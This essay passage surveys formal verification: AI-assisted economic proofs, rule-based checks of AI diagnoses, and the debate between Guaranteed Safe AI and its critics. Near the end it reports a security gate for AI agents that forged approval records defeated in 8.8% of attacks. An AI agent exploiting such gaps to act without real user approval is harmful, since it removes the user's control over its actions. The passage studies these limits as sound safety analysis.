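Economic theory consists largely of proofs, but economists don't yet routinely formalize equilibria and incentives in machine-checkable form. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 design a payment scheme to discourage grade inflation, using three different workflows. In the first, the model wrote a single careful proof. In the second, an OpenAI model tried to refute its claims while simulations tested them numerically, which exposed three false claims. In the third, a team of agents included a reviewer, which rejected one goal because the proposed reward for honest grading didn't depend on what the grader knew. The single proof was the most polished result but had the least checking. The comparison covers one problem run by one person, and Koren warns that the mathematics remains unverified. Even a Lean proof would not show whether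 the assumptions describe real students and teachers.

In medicine, software can apply a validated rule to recorded facts. Yin used the Alvarado score, which estimates the likelihood of appendicitis from eight findings, to check an AI model's diagnoses in invented cases. When findings are missing, the program reports the range of scores still possible. In one case the model was confident in its diagnosis, but the score could have been anywhere from 3 to 8, so the program did not support it. Another record lacked a blood count, but its score had to be between 7 and 9, high enough to support the diagnosis whatever the count was. The program can establish the score, but not whether the patient has appendicitis or whether the doctor recorded the findings correctly.

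A program can also check only part of design work. Yin describes one that checks images before printing, including their size, resolution, color mode and whether the pattern repeats without a visible seam. A person judges whether the design is good, and the program never passes an item that it couldn't check.

Yin lists legal analysis, along with diagnosis, among the tasks where no check can be complete, but doesn't work through an example. Software could confirm that a decision cited in a brief exists and contains the quoted words. But the two sides often dispute whether the decision supports the argument.

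### Formal guarantees about the real world

Some researchers hope to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that none will occur.

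As with Lean, the appeal is that nobody would have to understand the AI system, which may be enormous and opaque, as long as people could examine the world model and the specification.

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that advocates of formal verification expect too much from it. A proof is about symbols, and the world model it relies on only approximates the world. Ruling out the dangers people most want to exclude, such as an engineered disease, would require measurements nobody has and a precise model of biology, which is far too complicated to model that way. Physical equipment can also break or be tampered with after the proof is finished, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

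Both sides accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model, but they disagree about how good the model has to be. Experience with verified software partly supports each side. In the CompCert compiler and the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the verified code held up, and most of the bugs were in the code and assumptions around it, even though these were far simpler than a hospital or a city.

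Yin's levels of verification, published two years later, draw a similar boundary without discussing the proposal. Yin holds that a check can be complete only inside a domain defined in advance, and that questions about the open world never get beyond L2. One of Yin's examples is a security gate that lets an AI agent act only when the platform's records show that the user approved. In tests, the gate stopped every unauthorized action while the records were intact. When attackers could forge 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, because the gate still worked as designed but its designers had assumed that the records were intact.

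A model doesn't have to be exact to be useful, though. Engineers can certify a bridge for a given load without modeling every bolt, by assuming that the steel is weaker than it is. Similar cautious assumptions could support a guarantee that a machine will stay inside a fence or below a certain speed. Dickson's objection is stronger for the engineered disease, because nobody knows which simplifications of the biology would be cautious.
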